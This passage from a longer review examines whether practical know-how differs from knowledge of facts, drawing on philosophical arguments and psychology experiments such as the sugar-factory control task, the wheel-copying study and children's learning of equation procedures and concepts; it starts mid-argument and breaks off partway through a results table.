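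The comparison is imperfect because the person who hears about the murder does learn that Mark murdered Tina, and lacks only the witness's way of knowing it. An intellectualist who describes Hannah the same way has to say that she knows the relevant fact about riding, but not in a practical way. That reintroduces practical modes of presentation, or something like them.

### Learning from a manual

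People learn many tasks from words alone. Peet imagines Sally, a tourist who wants to visit a composer's house. A passer-by tells her it is the red house on Bond Street. If she knows how to find Bond Street, she now knows how to find the house. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (Grimm 2019) gives other everyday examples, such as working an unfamiliar shower, loosening the lid of a pickle jar by running it under hot water, and mixing a Tom Collins for the first time.

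Poston anticipated such cases and described an expert fisherman who hears how to tie a Bimini Twist, a complicated knot. In Poston's view, the fisherman learns only a fact about how one ought to tie it and then applies his existing general skill with knots, so no know-how has passed from one person to the other.

Peet replies with the example of Bill, who has only a vague idea of what a knot is. Someone tells him to fold a piece of string over itself, pass the end under the resulting loop and pull it tight. If Bill follows this, he knows how to tie an overhand knot, even though he had no skill with knots to apply. Peet also separates knowing how one *ought* to do something from knowing how to do it. If the only route Sally hears about crosses a zone that visitors must not enter, she learns how to find the house but not how she ought to find it.

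Poston could answer that Bill had a still more general skill, that of following instructions. Grimm thinks this stretches the idea of a skill too far, because knowing how to cook chicken tikka masala and knowing how to mix a cocktail would then both be refinements of the same very general skill. It is more natural to say that the cook learned something new by drawing on existing abilities. Poston is right that the learner must already have those abilities, but people who learn by practice also build on abilities they already have.

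Peet attributes the difference between knots and bicycles to how hard the instructions are to understand. A learner has to keep all the steps in mind at once, and may lack some of the concepts. Instructions for riding a bike would have to mention sensations of balance that people normally learn to recognise only by riding. Peet concludes that if Hannah understood everything Bill said, she would know how to ride, even if her body was not yet ready. This saves the inference about the bike, but it has a serious drawback. If people normally need practice to understand the instructions fully, then words alone are usually not enough, as Poston's example suggested.

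### Can anyone pass on understanding by telling?

Philosophers have made a similar claim about understanding why. Linda Zagzebski holds that one person cannot give understanding to another, although a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce it. Myles Burnyeat gave the example of a schoolboy who accepts that certain propositions prove a theorem. The boy may know that they do, but to understand why, he has to see for himself how they are connected. Hills adds that understanding involves abilities, which people rarely acquire through testimony alone.

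Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, replies that this view seems plausible because philosophers usually choose examples that are hard to understand. Some things are easy for anyone to understand, and others are easy for a person with the right background. The fire marshal's short explanation, for example, was enough for a father who already knew about batteries and sparks.

Grimm describes an announcement at Paddington Station in London that the train to King's Cross was late because a passenger was ill, and that travellers should go up one flight of stairs and turn left for the 205 bus. Grimm says everyone on the platform learned from this two-sentence announcement both why the train was late and how to get to King's Cross. Grimm accepts that this is very little understanding but thinks it still counts, because the passengers could now rule out a strike or faulty equipment.

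Grimm argues that telling works when the hearer is suitably prepared, and that this is true of facts as well. Someone who hears that phonemes can take variant allophones learns almost nothing if they don't know what phonemes and allophones are. Grimm concludes that testimony alone cannot show how know-how, understanding and knowledge of facts are related.

This weakens Poston's argument considerably, but learning to ride a bike still differs from coming to understand the sentence about phonemes. A speaker can prepare someone for that sentence by explaining its two terms, but words alone will not prepare Hannah to ride. This difference separates tasks that need newly trained movements or judgement from tasks that do not. It does not separate know-how from knowledge of facts, because people can learn some know-how from words, such as how to open a door with a code or cook a dish from a recipe.

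### How instructions become a skill

The psychologist John Anderson developed an influential account of how this happens. *Acquisition of cognitive skill* describes a learner who first interprets facts about a task while performing it, and later has procedures that perform it directly. Anderson built this account into ACT, a computer model of the mind that stores facts in a network of propositions and procedures as "productions", which are rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that".

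One of Grimm's everyday examples can show how the change works. A caller in New York wants to telephone a friend in England and reads that one must dial 011, then 44, then the friend's number. In a simplified version of the account, the caller's skill in dialling the first two parts develops as follows:

- **Interpreting the facts.** The caller has only general rules for following instructions, such as "if a step is finished, recall the next one" and "if you have recalled a step, carry it out". Dialling 011 and then 44 uses each rule twice, so it takes four applications of a rule. This is slow, and it goes wrong if the caller cannot recall a step at the right moment.
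- **Building the facts into rules.** With practice, the caller acquires the rules "if you want to call England and have dialled nothing, dial 011" and "if you want to call England and have dialled 011, dial 44". The caller no longer has to recall the instructions, and two applications are enough. Anderson calls this proceduralization.
- **Merging the rules.** Since one of these rules always follows the other, they combine into "if you want to call England, dial 01144". One application now does the work of four. Anderson calls this composition, and uses the term "knowledge compilation" for proceduralization and composition together.
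- **Strengthening the rule.** Each further use strengthens the rule, so the caller applies it faster. The gains become smaller as practice continues.

The resulting rule is fast but narrow. To call France, whose code is 33, the caller has to go back to the facts and remember which digits stand for the country. Someone who has forgotten those facts can still call England without hesitation.

In a later version of the theory, learners often start from examples instead of general instructions. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe a person who finds the solution to a similar problem in a textbook or in memory and adapts it. With repetition, the person develops a general rule and stops consulting the example. If so, an explanation may teach a procedure mainly by giving the learner an example to copy.

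Intellectualists can cite this account because the caller knows how to call England after the first reading, when the knowledge still consists of facts. Their opponents can cite it because the practised caller relies on a rule that ACT does not store as a fact. The account fits learning to ride a bicycle less well, because it assumes that the learner can already carry out each instruction, as the caller can already press keys. It also does not easily fit the case of HM, whose tracing improved although he remembered no facts about the task between trials.

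### The control panel

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested whether instructions for operating a device are more helpful when they explain how it works. They built a control panel with switches, buttons and indicator lights, and taught 40 people ten procedures for making one of the lights flash. Two were for normal operation and eight for malfunctions, in some of which the right response was to report that the device could not work.

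Half of the participants learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a fictional account of how the device worked, based on the television series *Star Trek*. In it, the panel controlled a weapon on a starship. Power flowed from the ship to an energy booster, then to two accumulators that stored it, and from either accumulator to the weapon. This group had to pass a quiz on the account before continuing, and could see a diagram of it while they trained. Both groups then received the same training in the procedures.

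| Average result | With the account | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn one procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Errors per procedure during teaching | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Correct responses, same day | 82% | 70% |
| Correct responses, one week later | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts used one week later, where possible | 48% | 16% |

Kieras and Bovair deliberately made some procedures inefficient. For example, one procedure had people complete the remaining steps before reporting a fault, even when the booster's light stayed off and the weapon therefore could not fire. People who knew what the light meant were much more likely to notice that those steps were unnecessary.

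However, participants took about 19 minutes to learn the account, and it saved them less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so it would not have been worth the time for someone who only needed to learn the procedures quickly. Most of the saving came from a few procedures, especially those in which an accumulator failed for the first time. The account also seems to have encouraged one kind of mistake. People who had studied it were more likely to decide wrongly that the device could not work and so never press the firing button.

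In a second study, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew the account took an average of 7.4 actions to find their first procedure, which required at least seven. Four of the five who did not know it began with a procedure that required only five actions, but they took an average of 26 to find it. They tried combinations of controls, and several suspected the experimenters of tricking them. But by their last round of malfunctions, they needed no more actions than the other group, so trial and error had taught them much the same procedures.

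Kieras and Bovair conclude that an account of how a device works helps when people can use it to infer what to do, and that the account need not be deep. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras reports that people were helped by information from which they could infer the exact steps, such as how the controls connect to the parts inside. Information about the system's overall function and principles was not important. A computer simulation based on this idea used how much people had to infer at each step to predict how long they would pause between actions, and the recorded times supported the predictions.

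The story correctly represented how the lights and switches depended on one another, which was the part the participants needed, although the starship was fictional and they did not learn how a real weapon works. The finding also explains why most people can use a telephone without knowing anything about the network. They can see what to do next without inferring it from the mechanism.

### When instructions interfere with a movement

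Operating the panel required no difficult movements, but sport often does, and there detailed instructions may sometimes make a skill less reliable. The best-known evidence is in *Knowledge, knerves and know-how* (1992), by the sport psychologist Rich Masters. He taught novices to putt golf balls, giving some of them instructions on technique. Others received no instructions and had to call out random letters while putting, which was meant to keep them from forming their own rules. Masters then put the golfers under pressure by offering money and having an expert assess them. Those who had learned without rules continued to improve, while those who had learned from instructions did not. Masters's explanation is that anxious people try to control their movements with the rules they know, which disrupts movements they could otherwise make automatically.

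However, the golfers who had called out letters no longer had to do so in the final test, and this alone could have improved their putting. Later experiments had conflicting results. Hardy, Mullen and Jones (1996) kept some golfers calling out letters under pressure, and they still improved, whereas Bright and Freedman (1998) attributed the improvement to the end of the letter task. The studies are therefore a reason to be careful with detailed rules for movements, but not strong evidence that instruction generally harms movement.

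Instructions can also be wrong because experts do not always know what they do. A coach who shared the ball catchers' false belief about where they look would pass it on to beginners.

### Where practice is needed

An explanation can be enough when the learner can already carry out each step and can tell when to do it. Most adults meet this condition for the clock instructions, a door code and a simple recipe. If there are too many steps to remember, a written list may solve the problem. Ryle's chess player needs practice to judge which maxim fits the position. Hannah needs practice for a more basic reason, since keeping her balance is one of the steps and she cannot yet do it. Practice makes the caller to England faster, but the first call can succeed without it.

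Words can help even when a learner also needs practice. Small (2014), in *The Transmission of Skill*, complains that intellectualists and their opponents both focus on what people learn from their own practice and neglect what they learn from an expert's teaching. As Cath describes Small's view, teacher and learner take part in guided practice together. The teacher can then correct a particular attempt, which a manual cannot do. Peet notes that people learning a musical instrument often come to understand an instruction better while trying to follow it. An explanation that achieved little the first time may therefore be worth repeating once the pupil has practised.

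## Can people do something well without knowing why it works?

Anna regulates her clock without ever wondering what the nut does to the swing. Her case is easy to accept because she only has to raise the bob when the clock runs slow. Psychologists have studied whether people can also learn to control less predictable systems without knowing the principle behind them, and whether learning the principle helps.

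### The sugar factory

In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) had people control simple systems on a computer and then answer written questions about them. In the best-known task, the participant manages a sugar factory. On each turn, the participant chooses how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and sees how much sugar the factory produces. The aim is to reach a production target, such as 9,000 tons, and stay there.

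The manager does not know the rule that determines production. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give it as an equation, with workers counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons:

new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Output always stays between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. On about two-thirds of turns, the computer shifts it up or down by 1,000 tons at random, so any output within 1,000 tons of the target counts as a success.

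Suppose the factory has just produced 6,000 tons and the manager employs 900 workers. Without the random shifts, the next output is 18 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. If the manager keeps 900 workers, output then falls to 18 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons, and continues to alternate between the two figures. If the factory had just produced 9,000 tons, however, 900 workers would have kept it on target. No single number of workers always works, because the right number depends on the previous output.

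With practice, people got better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it. For one question, they had to predict how much a factory producing 6,000 tons with 600 workers would produce if the workforce rose to 900. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, report that many participants, when asked how they had reached the target, protested that they were "unable to put it into words". Others wrote only that they had increased and decreased the workforce to change the sugar level.

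Verbal instruction had the opposite effect. People who received a detailed explanation of the system, which amounted to the equation in words, answered more questions correctly but controlled the system no better. Those who also had to think aloud during the task improved at both. Thinking aloud without the explanation improved neither. The evidence on this last point is mixed, because McGeorge and Burton found in *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance in a dynamic systems task* that people controlled a similar system better when they had to state their reasoning.

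The explanation did not help by itself, possibly because people had to rearrange the equation before they could use it. The equation gives the output for a given number of workers, but a manager needs to know how many workers to employ to reach a target. To raise output from 6,000 tons to 9,000, the manager must add 6 and 9 and halve the result. This gives 7.5, in hundreds of workers, so either 700 or 800 workers will bring output close enough. People may not have thought of doing this in the middle of the task, and thinking aloud may have prompted them. If so, they resembled Ryle's chess player, who could recite the maxims but not apply them.

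### What the managers had learned

The effect of practice seems to show that people can control a system without being aware of what they have learned. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, object that the questions may have been about the wrong knowledge. They discuss a counterpart to the sugar task in which people try to make a simulated person friendly. Applied to the factory, their suggestion is that a manager may simply remember which moves worked in which situations, such as hiring 800 workers after an output of 6,000 tons. These memories would improve control but would not help much with questions about the general rule. Learning the rule would improve the answers without adding to the remembered moves. A manager who could not state the rule might still be able to report the moves if asked.

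Later experiments support this suggestion. Dienes and Berry describe one by Marescaux, Luc and Karnas (1989), who asked sugar-factory managers what they would do next in particular situations, such as after employing 400 workers and producing 8,000 tons. They answered well when the situation came from their own session and the target was the one they had practised with, but poorly when the experimenters had made up the situation at random. Dienes and Fahey (1995) likewise found that people did best in situations they had already handled successfully, and no better than chance in new ones.

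Buchner and colleagues offer a related explanation for Berry and Broadbent's further finding that people who controlled the systems better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. A good manager keeps the factory near its target and so rarely sees how it behaves elsewhere, while a poor manager sees more of the combinations that the questions cover. In an experiment with 38 students, those who had seen more combinations in the second half of the session hit the target less often but answered more questions correctly. A second experiment, with 81 students, fits the explanation less well. Students whose target kept changing saw more combinations than those with a constant target (an average of 40, compared with 31), yet they answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2, compared with 9.7).

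People may also be able to do something for some time before they can explain what they are doing. In a 1989 experiment by the psychologists Stanley, Mathews, Buss and Kotler-Cope, learners wrote full instructions after every ten turns, and other people then tried to follow them. According to Dienes and Berry, the instructions helped those people only if the learners had written them about four rounds after their own control improved.

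The sugar factory managers did not know the rule, so they did not know why their moves worked. But someone who remembers that 800 workers raised output from 6,000 tons to close to 9,000 knows a fact about how to reach the target, and intellectualists hold that know-how consists in knowing such facts. The sugar factory therefore does not show that people can have know-how without knowing any facts.

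Know-how of this sort can be narrow. In a 1988 study, Berry and Broadbent gave people pairs of tasks with the same hidden equation. Practice with one simulated person helped with another, but not with a task about buses or trains. Telling people how two similar tasks were connected reduced the benefit. Dienes and Berry report that when the relation between action and result is easier to notice, people learn something general and can respond correctly in new situations.

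### Improving a wheel by copying

Other people can also copy a manager's successful moves and keep using them after the manager is gone. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a 2019 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues studied whether people can improve a device through such copying without understanding it any better. The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. It had four spokes with a movable weight on each, and participants had to place the weights so that the wheel reached the bottom as quickly as possible.

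The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. A wheel with its weights close to the axle has a lower moment of inertia, so it is easier to set spinning. A wheel with more of its weight at the top and on the downhill side has a higher centre of mass that is further forward, so it gets a better start. The best wheel is a compromise, because moving a weight outwards to improve the start also makes the wheel harder to spin.

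The researchers arranged 70 French university students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, an increase of 18 per cent. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154.

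After building their wheels, the students judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs tested whether they understood the effect of inertia, and the other five tested the effect of the centre of mass. Students' understanding did not improve along the chains, although the wheels improved considerably. The first students averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth 4.47, when guessing would give about 3.3.

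In another 14 chains of five, each student also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on. This made no clear difference to the speed of the wheels. Overall understanding barely changed either, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test than those in the first set. Most theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia, 17 a theory about the centre of mass, 6 a theory that covered both, and 18 a theory that mentioned neither.

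The partial theories still affected what students learned. Those who read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on the questions about inertia than students who received no theory, but worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the reverse pattern. This is probably because each theory led students to try only some kinds of wheel. Students who had no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels had similar gaps in their understanding. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a correct explanation of one factor can keep a learner from discovering another.

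Critics think understanding played a larger role in the experiment than it may seem. One of them, Morin, points out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still understanding and that learners do not tinker at random. The students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. Researchers who ran a follow-up with the same wheel also argue that reasoning about how the device works is important. Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, accepts that intelligence plays a part but thinks the evidence favours copying as the main explanation.

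The test results support Morin's point, since even the first students did somewhat better than chance. The experiment therefore shows that a device can improve without any growth in its makers' understanding, but not that they needed no understanding. It also does not separate know-how from knowledge of facts, because the fifth student in a chain could see that a certain arrangement of weights was fast and build a fast wheel by copying it.

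### Cyclists and ball players

People can also ride a bicycle well without knowing how it works. In *The science of cycology*, Lawson tested people's knowledge of a bicycle's basic design and found frequent, serious mistakes. For example, some thought the chain went around both wheels, which would make steering almost impossible. According to NPR Illinois (2015), over a quarter of participants chose the wrong chain position in one study, and 43 per cent did in another. People with more bicycle expertise still made mistakes, though fewer.

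A lack of words cannot explain these people's mistakes, because they only had to choose the right arrangement. A lack of memory is a better explanation, though some people still made mistakes with a real bicycle in front of them. In an informal account under the same title, Lawson mentions Kevin O'Regan's suggestion that people use the world as an "outside memory" and store little of what they can find out by looking.

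Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, point out that a person can ride a bicycle, and even notice that a loose chain has stopped it working, without completely understanding it. They also note that English often blurs the difference between knowing how to operate a device and knowing how it works. Someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People may also confuse the two when judging their own knowledge, which is one reason they overrate their understanding.

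A cyclist can be wrong about a bicycle's chain, but people can also be wrong about their own actions. The ball players, for example, do not realise that their eyes jump ahead of the ball. This counts against intellectualism because knowing a fact normally requires believing it. Intellectualists reply that the players' actions show a true belief about their method, but this assumes that they follow the method intentionally. They catch the ball intentionally, but it is doubtful that they intentionally look ahead of it, since they would deny doing so. An intellectualist could answer that the players believe "this way" works without realising that it includes looking ahead, just as someone can admire the morning star without realising that it is the evening star. That would make their beliefs consistent, but it again relies on the disputed idea of a practical mode of presentation.

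### Does a person have to be able to say what they know?

The sugar-factory managers and the ball players seem to support the argument that know-how cannot be knowledge of facts because people often cannot put it into words. Jerry Fodor and Robert Stalnaker reply that knowing how to do something differs from knowing how to explain it. This is a good reason not to treat a poor description as proof of ignorance, but it does not show that people who cannot describe what they do still know a fact about it.

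Stanley uses the example of a boxer who can only say "This is the way" and act it out to argue that someone can know a fact without being able to describe it. Much ordinary factual knowledge also depends on pointing. A carpenter who picks up a chisel and says "This is the tool for the job" may have no better description of it, but still knows that it is the right tool.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this comparison. The carpenter can hold up the whole chisel, but a person usually carries out only part of a way of doing something at a time. The boxer can demonstrate his response to one punch, but his way of fighting also includes responses to punches nobody has thrown yet. Similarly, a manager who hires 800 workers after an output of 6,000 tons has not shown what to do after 11,000. The boxer's "this" may therefore not pick out everything he knows how to do.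 Intellectualists can instead hold that practical ways of thinking about a task differ from the concepts people use to describe it, so a person can know a fact in a practical way without being able to state it.

Knowing a fact probably does not require language, either. People naturally say that a dog knows that its owner is arriving, or that a baby knows that its mother is in the room. Stanley and Williamson use such examples to answer the objection that intellectualism makes know-how too sophisticated for animals and infants. If these descriptions are literally true, animals and infants can know facts without words. The reply is less convincing for insects. We may say that ants know how to carry food back to the nest, but we have less evidence that they have the concepts that knowing a fact seems to require. An intellectualist can answer that ants behave as if they had know-how but are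 guided by something different from what guides people.

Experiments give another reason not to assume that people lack knowledge they don't report. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) had people study strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judge whether new strings followed them too. People were right 63 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They also wrote down the rules they thought they had used, but these rules gave the right answer for only 53 per cent of the same strings. In an earlier experiment, Dulany and colleagues (1984) asked people not to state rules but only to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and these marks accounted for their judgements. People may also fail to report something because they are unsure of it, or because they do not think of it at the first attempt.

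Dienes and Berry accept that such tests can bring out much of what people seemed unable to say, but they think some of this knowledge is unconscious in another sense, because people don't know they have it. People sometimes judge the strings correctly more often than chance even when they believe they are guessing. Many people in the sugar-factory experiments also said they had relied on intuition or mostly guessed, but by 1997 nobody had directly tested whether they controlled the factory well on the turns when they thought they were guessing.

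## In learning mathematics, how do procedures and concepts affect each other?

The students who copied each other's wheels built faster ones without understanding them any better. Psychologists have studied this gap between doing and understanding most thoroughly in school mathematics. A teacher can explain either a procedure or the idea behind it in otherwise similar lessons, and researchers can then test whether teaching one improves knowledge of the other. Pupils show procedural knowledge by solving problems, and conceptual knowledge by answering questions about the principle or judging unfamiliar methods. Researchers disagree about how well these tests separate the two.

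### The equivalence problem

Much of this research uses problems like this one:

3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __

The answer is 9, and a child can find it by several correct procedures. One, which researchers call "equalizing", is to add the numbers on the left to get 12, then work out what to add to 3 to make 12. Another is to subtract the 3 on the right from 12. A third, which they call "grouping", is to ignore the 3 on each side and add 4 and 5.

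All three procedures work because the two sides of an equation stand for the same amount, an idea called mathematical equivalence. To understand it, a child has to know what it means for two amounts to be equal, that the equals sign means "the same as", and that an equation has two sides.

Most American children between about 8 and 11 get the problem wrong. Some add the numbers before the equals sign, ignore the 3 after it, and answer 12. Others add all four numbers and answer 15. Both groups seem to read the equals sign as an instruction to add. They probably learned this from thousands of sums in which the sign comes just before the answer. In an ordinary sum such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __, both wrong procedures give the right answer.

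### Teaching the idea or the procedure

Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999), in *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, used these problems to test whether each kind of knowledge leads to the other. They studied 86 children with an average age of ten, from two schools near Pittsburgh. On a short classroom test, 27 of the children solved at least one of two equivalence problems and 59 solved neither. They randomly divided the 59 into three groups, but dropped 11 who solved a problem just before the lesson.

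One group of 17 children had a lesson on the idea of equality. The experimenter pointed to the equals sign and to each side of a problem, and explained that the numbers after the sign need to add up to the same amount as the numbers before it, but did not say how to find the missing number. Another group of 15 had a lesson on grouping. The experimenter pointed to the number that appeared on both sides and said that all they needed to do was add the other two, without explaining why the method works. The remaining 16 children had no lesson.

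Both lessons lasted only a few minutes. Each child tried a problem, heard the explanation again, tried another, and then solved four more of the same type. The next day, all the children attempted ten problems that differed from those in the lesson. In some, the blank came straight after the equals sign. Others used multiplication or had no number that appeared on both sides.

The children also took two tests of conceptual knowledge, both at the start and again the next day. One had seven questions, such as what the equals sign means. In the other, the children heard how pupils at another school had supposedly solved some problems, and rated three correct and three incorrect procedures as "very smart", "kind of smart" or "not so smart".

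| Result | Lesson on the idea | Lesson on the procedure | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct procedure on problems like those in the lesson | 82% | 93% | not tested that day |
| Improved on the questions about equivalence | 76% | 53% | 38% |
| Improved at judging procedures | 71% | 53% | 31% |
| New types of problem solved, out of ten | 5.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Teaching the idea produced a clear improvement in procedures. Most children in that group worked out a correct procedure themselves, usually equalizing. They solved about as many of the original problems as the children taught a procedure directly, and did much better on the new types. Children who had learned grouping mostly went back to adding all the numbers or switched to another common mistake. Grouping doesn't work when no number appears on both sides, but these children also did worse when only the position of the blank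 changed. The average for the children with no lesson is misleading, because four of them solved all ten new problems and the others solved almost none.

The evidence that teaching the procedure helped children understand the idea is weaker. The children who learned grouping became better at judging procedures mainly because they now rated grouping highly. When Rittle-Johnson and Alibali left that rating out, these children's scores fell slightly, while the scores of the children who had learned the idea still rose. On the seven questions, eight of the 15 children who learned grouping improved, compared with six of the 16 who had no lesson. The main statistical test combined the two groups that had lessons, so it does not show that the lesson on grouping was better than no lesson.

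The lesson on the concept may have had an advantage because it came close to describing a procedure. A child who hears that both sides must add up to the same amount can easily work out the equalizing procedure. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali acknowledge that a more abstract lesson might not have worked as well, and that the procedures were fairly easy for children of this age to discover. Kieras and Bovair found something similar with the control panel, where an account of the device helped people who could infer from it what to do.

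The first test also showed that children can solve these problems without fully understanding them. Of the 27 who had solved at least one problem in class, only 30 per cent could define the equals sign correctly and a third could identify the two sides of an equation.

### Which comes first?

Schneider, Rittle-Johnson and Star (2011), in *Relations Among Conceptual Knowledge, Procedural Knowledge, and Procedural Flexibility*, describe four views about how the two kinds of knowledge develop. Each has some evidence in its favour:

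- Concepts come first. Children are born with some grasp of a principle or learn it from adults, and then use it to build procedures. For example, many young children recognise that changing the order of two numbers does not change their sum before they use this to make their own sums easier.
- Procedures come first. Children practise a procedure and gradually work out the principle behind it. Three- and four-year-olds often count correctly before they realise that they can count the objects in any order.
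- The two develop independently. Many pupils learn to multiply fractions or subtract large numbers correctly, but never seem to understand why the methods work.
- The two develop back and forth. An improvement in either kind of knowledge leads to an improvement in the other, which leads to further improvement in the first.

The back-and-forth view, also called the iterative model, fits most of these examples because it allows learning to begin with either procedures or concepts. This also makes it harder to refute. A case in which concepts came first counts against it only if the procedure then fails to improve the child's understanding.

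Rittle-Johnson and Alibali suggest how conceptual and procedural knowledge might help each other. A child who understands equivalence can see that adding all the numbers must be wrong, and so has a reason to look for another procedure. Understanding also directs attention to the parts of the problem that matter, such as the position of the equals sign. In turn, a child who can carry out a procedure easily has more attention left for thinking about why it works. A child who used to answer 15 and now gets 9 may also be surprised enough to wonder why.

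Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015), in *Not a One-Way Street*, reviewed the research and concluded that knowledge of procedures and knowledge of concepts affect each other. Some of their evidence comes from studies that tested the same pupils more than once. For example, Schneider and colleagues tested two groups of middle-school pupils before and after lessons on solving equations. The 228 pupils in one group had learned very little about the topic, while the 304 in the other had already spent much of a year preparing for algebra. In both groups, pupils who began with more knowledge of either procedures or concepts tended to gain more knowledge of the other.

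Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. In a 2009 study by Katherine Canobi, children practised arithmetic for ten minutes on nine occasions. Some solved problems in an order that brought out a principle, for example with 3 + 6 straight after 6 + 3. Others solved the same problems in random order. The first group improved in both procedures and concepts, while the second made only modest gains in procedures and none in concepts. Practice can therefore improve understanding if neighbouring problems make the principle easy to notice. The result also helps explain why so many pupils can multiply fractions without understanding the method.

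### How strongly does each predict the other?

Dlugosch (2023), in *Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, combined the results of 34 studies in a meta-analysis. The 7,253 learners in these studies took mathematics tests at two different times. Dlugosch estimated how well conceptual knowledge at the first test predicted procedural knowledge at the second, and vice versa, after allowing for how much of the predicted kind of knowledge the learners already had.

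The estimated effect was 0.27 standard deviations from concepts to procedures and 0.22 from procedures to concepts. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If two pupils start with the same score for procedures but one scores a standard deviation higher for concepts, that pupil will later score, on average, about 0.27 standard deviations higher for procedures. Dlugosch counts both effects as large for this kind of analysis, since a pupil's earlier score on the same test usually explains much of the later one.

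The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, since their plausible ranges overlap (0.22 to 0.32 for the first and 0.17 to 0.27 for the second). Concepts therefore do not have the clear advantage they had in Rittle-Johnson and Alibali's experiment. This may be because the children in the experiment spent a few minutes on a single procedure, while many of the pupils in the meta-analysis had months or years to use what they knew.

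But a prediction is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment. Good teaching, high motivation or general ability could improve both kinds of knowledge, so that each would predict the other without causing it. Dlugosch's statistical model adjusts for earlier scores but cannot fully separate lasting differences between pupils from changes within each pupil. Dlugosch also left out nine of the 60 sets of results because they influenced the estimates unusually strongly.

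Dlugosch found no significant differences between age groups, school levels or branches of mathematics. However, several of these comparisons included few studies, and for some, the calculations did not reach a reliable solution. The pattern may therefore vary more than the results suggest. For instance, younger children might rely more on procedures and older ones on concepts, as some earlier researchers proposed.

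### Which should a teacher explain first?

Even if each kind of knowledge helps the other, one order of teaching could work best. In 2014 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, an American professional body, stated that fluency with procedures "follows and builds on a foundation of conceptual understanding". Rittle-Johnson and colleagues looked for evidence for this claim in their 2015 review, but found no study that compared teaching concepts before procedures with teaching the same material in the opposite order.

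Supporters of teaching concepts first often cite classrooms where teachers spent a long time on concepts before introducing standard methods. Pupils in these classrooms understood more than pupils in ordinary ones and were about as good at procedures. But teachers in the ordinary classrooms often taught very little about concepts, so the difference may have had nothing to do with the order of teaching.

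A few experiments come closer to answering the question:

- Michelle Perry (1991) gave children a few minutes of teaching about equivalence problems. Those who heard only about the idea did best on new types of problem. Those who heard about both the idea and a procedure did no better than those who heard only about the procedure, whichever explanation came first.
- Dolores Pesek and David Kirshner (2000) taught fifth-grade pupils about area and perimeter. Some learned the standard formulas before a set of lessons on the concepts, while others had only the lessons on the concepts. The pupils who had learned the formulas first scored 42 per cent on the final test and the others 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
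- Rittle-Johnson and Kenneth Koedinger (2009) gave sixth-grade pupils six computer lessons on decimals. Some had all the lessons on place value before the lessons on adding and subtracting, and others alternated between the two. Both groups understood decimals equally well at the end, but those who had alternated were better at the calculations.

Perry's result is surprising because adding a correct procedure to the lesson seems to have cancelled the benefit of explaining the idea. Perhaps children who have a method that works stop thinking about why it does. But the teaching lasted only a few minutes, and the result may not hold over a school year, when pupils have time to return to the idea. Of the three studies, only the one on decimals gave all pupils the same lessons and varied just the order, and neither group in it began with a lesson on procedures.

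Rittle-Johnson and colleagues suspect that no single order is best. The studies give some reason to start with a short lesson on the concept and then alternate between concepts and procedures, but no good reason to postpone procedures until pupils understand the concepts thoroughly.

### What explaining to oneself adds

About half of the children who learned grouping also improved on the questions about equivalence. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali suggest that these may have been the children who tried to work out why the method was correct. Psychologists call this "self-explanation", which means making sense of new information by explaining it to oneself. The explanation has to go beyond what the book or teacher said, so repeating the steps does not count.

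*Promoting Transfer* (Rittle-Johnson, 2006) tested whether prompting children to explain answers would help them learn. Eighty-five children aged 8 to 11 worked on equivalence problems. Some were taught a correct procedure and others had to invent one. Within each group, the experimenter asked some of the children to explain why given answers were right or wrong. These children were better at solving both familiar and new types of problem, immediately and two weeks later, whether or not they had been taught the procedure.

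However, the children did no better on the separate test of conceptual knowledge. When the experimenter asked why an answer was correct, they usually described how to get it. Asking pupils why something works can therefore improve their know-how without much improving their understanding.

*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) combined this study with 25 other experiments on learners from preschool to adulthood. Each experiment compared learners who were prompted to explain with learners who were not. The table shows the average benefit of prompting in standard deviations, with its plausible range in brackets. Here "transfer" means adapting procedures to kinds of problems that were not in the lesson.

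| Outcome | Tested the same day | Tested after a week to a month |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 0.28 (0.07 to 0.49) | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.39) |
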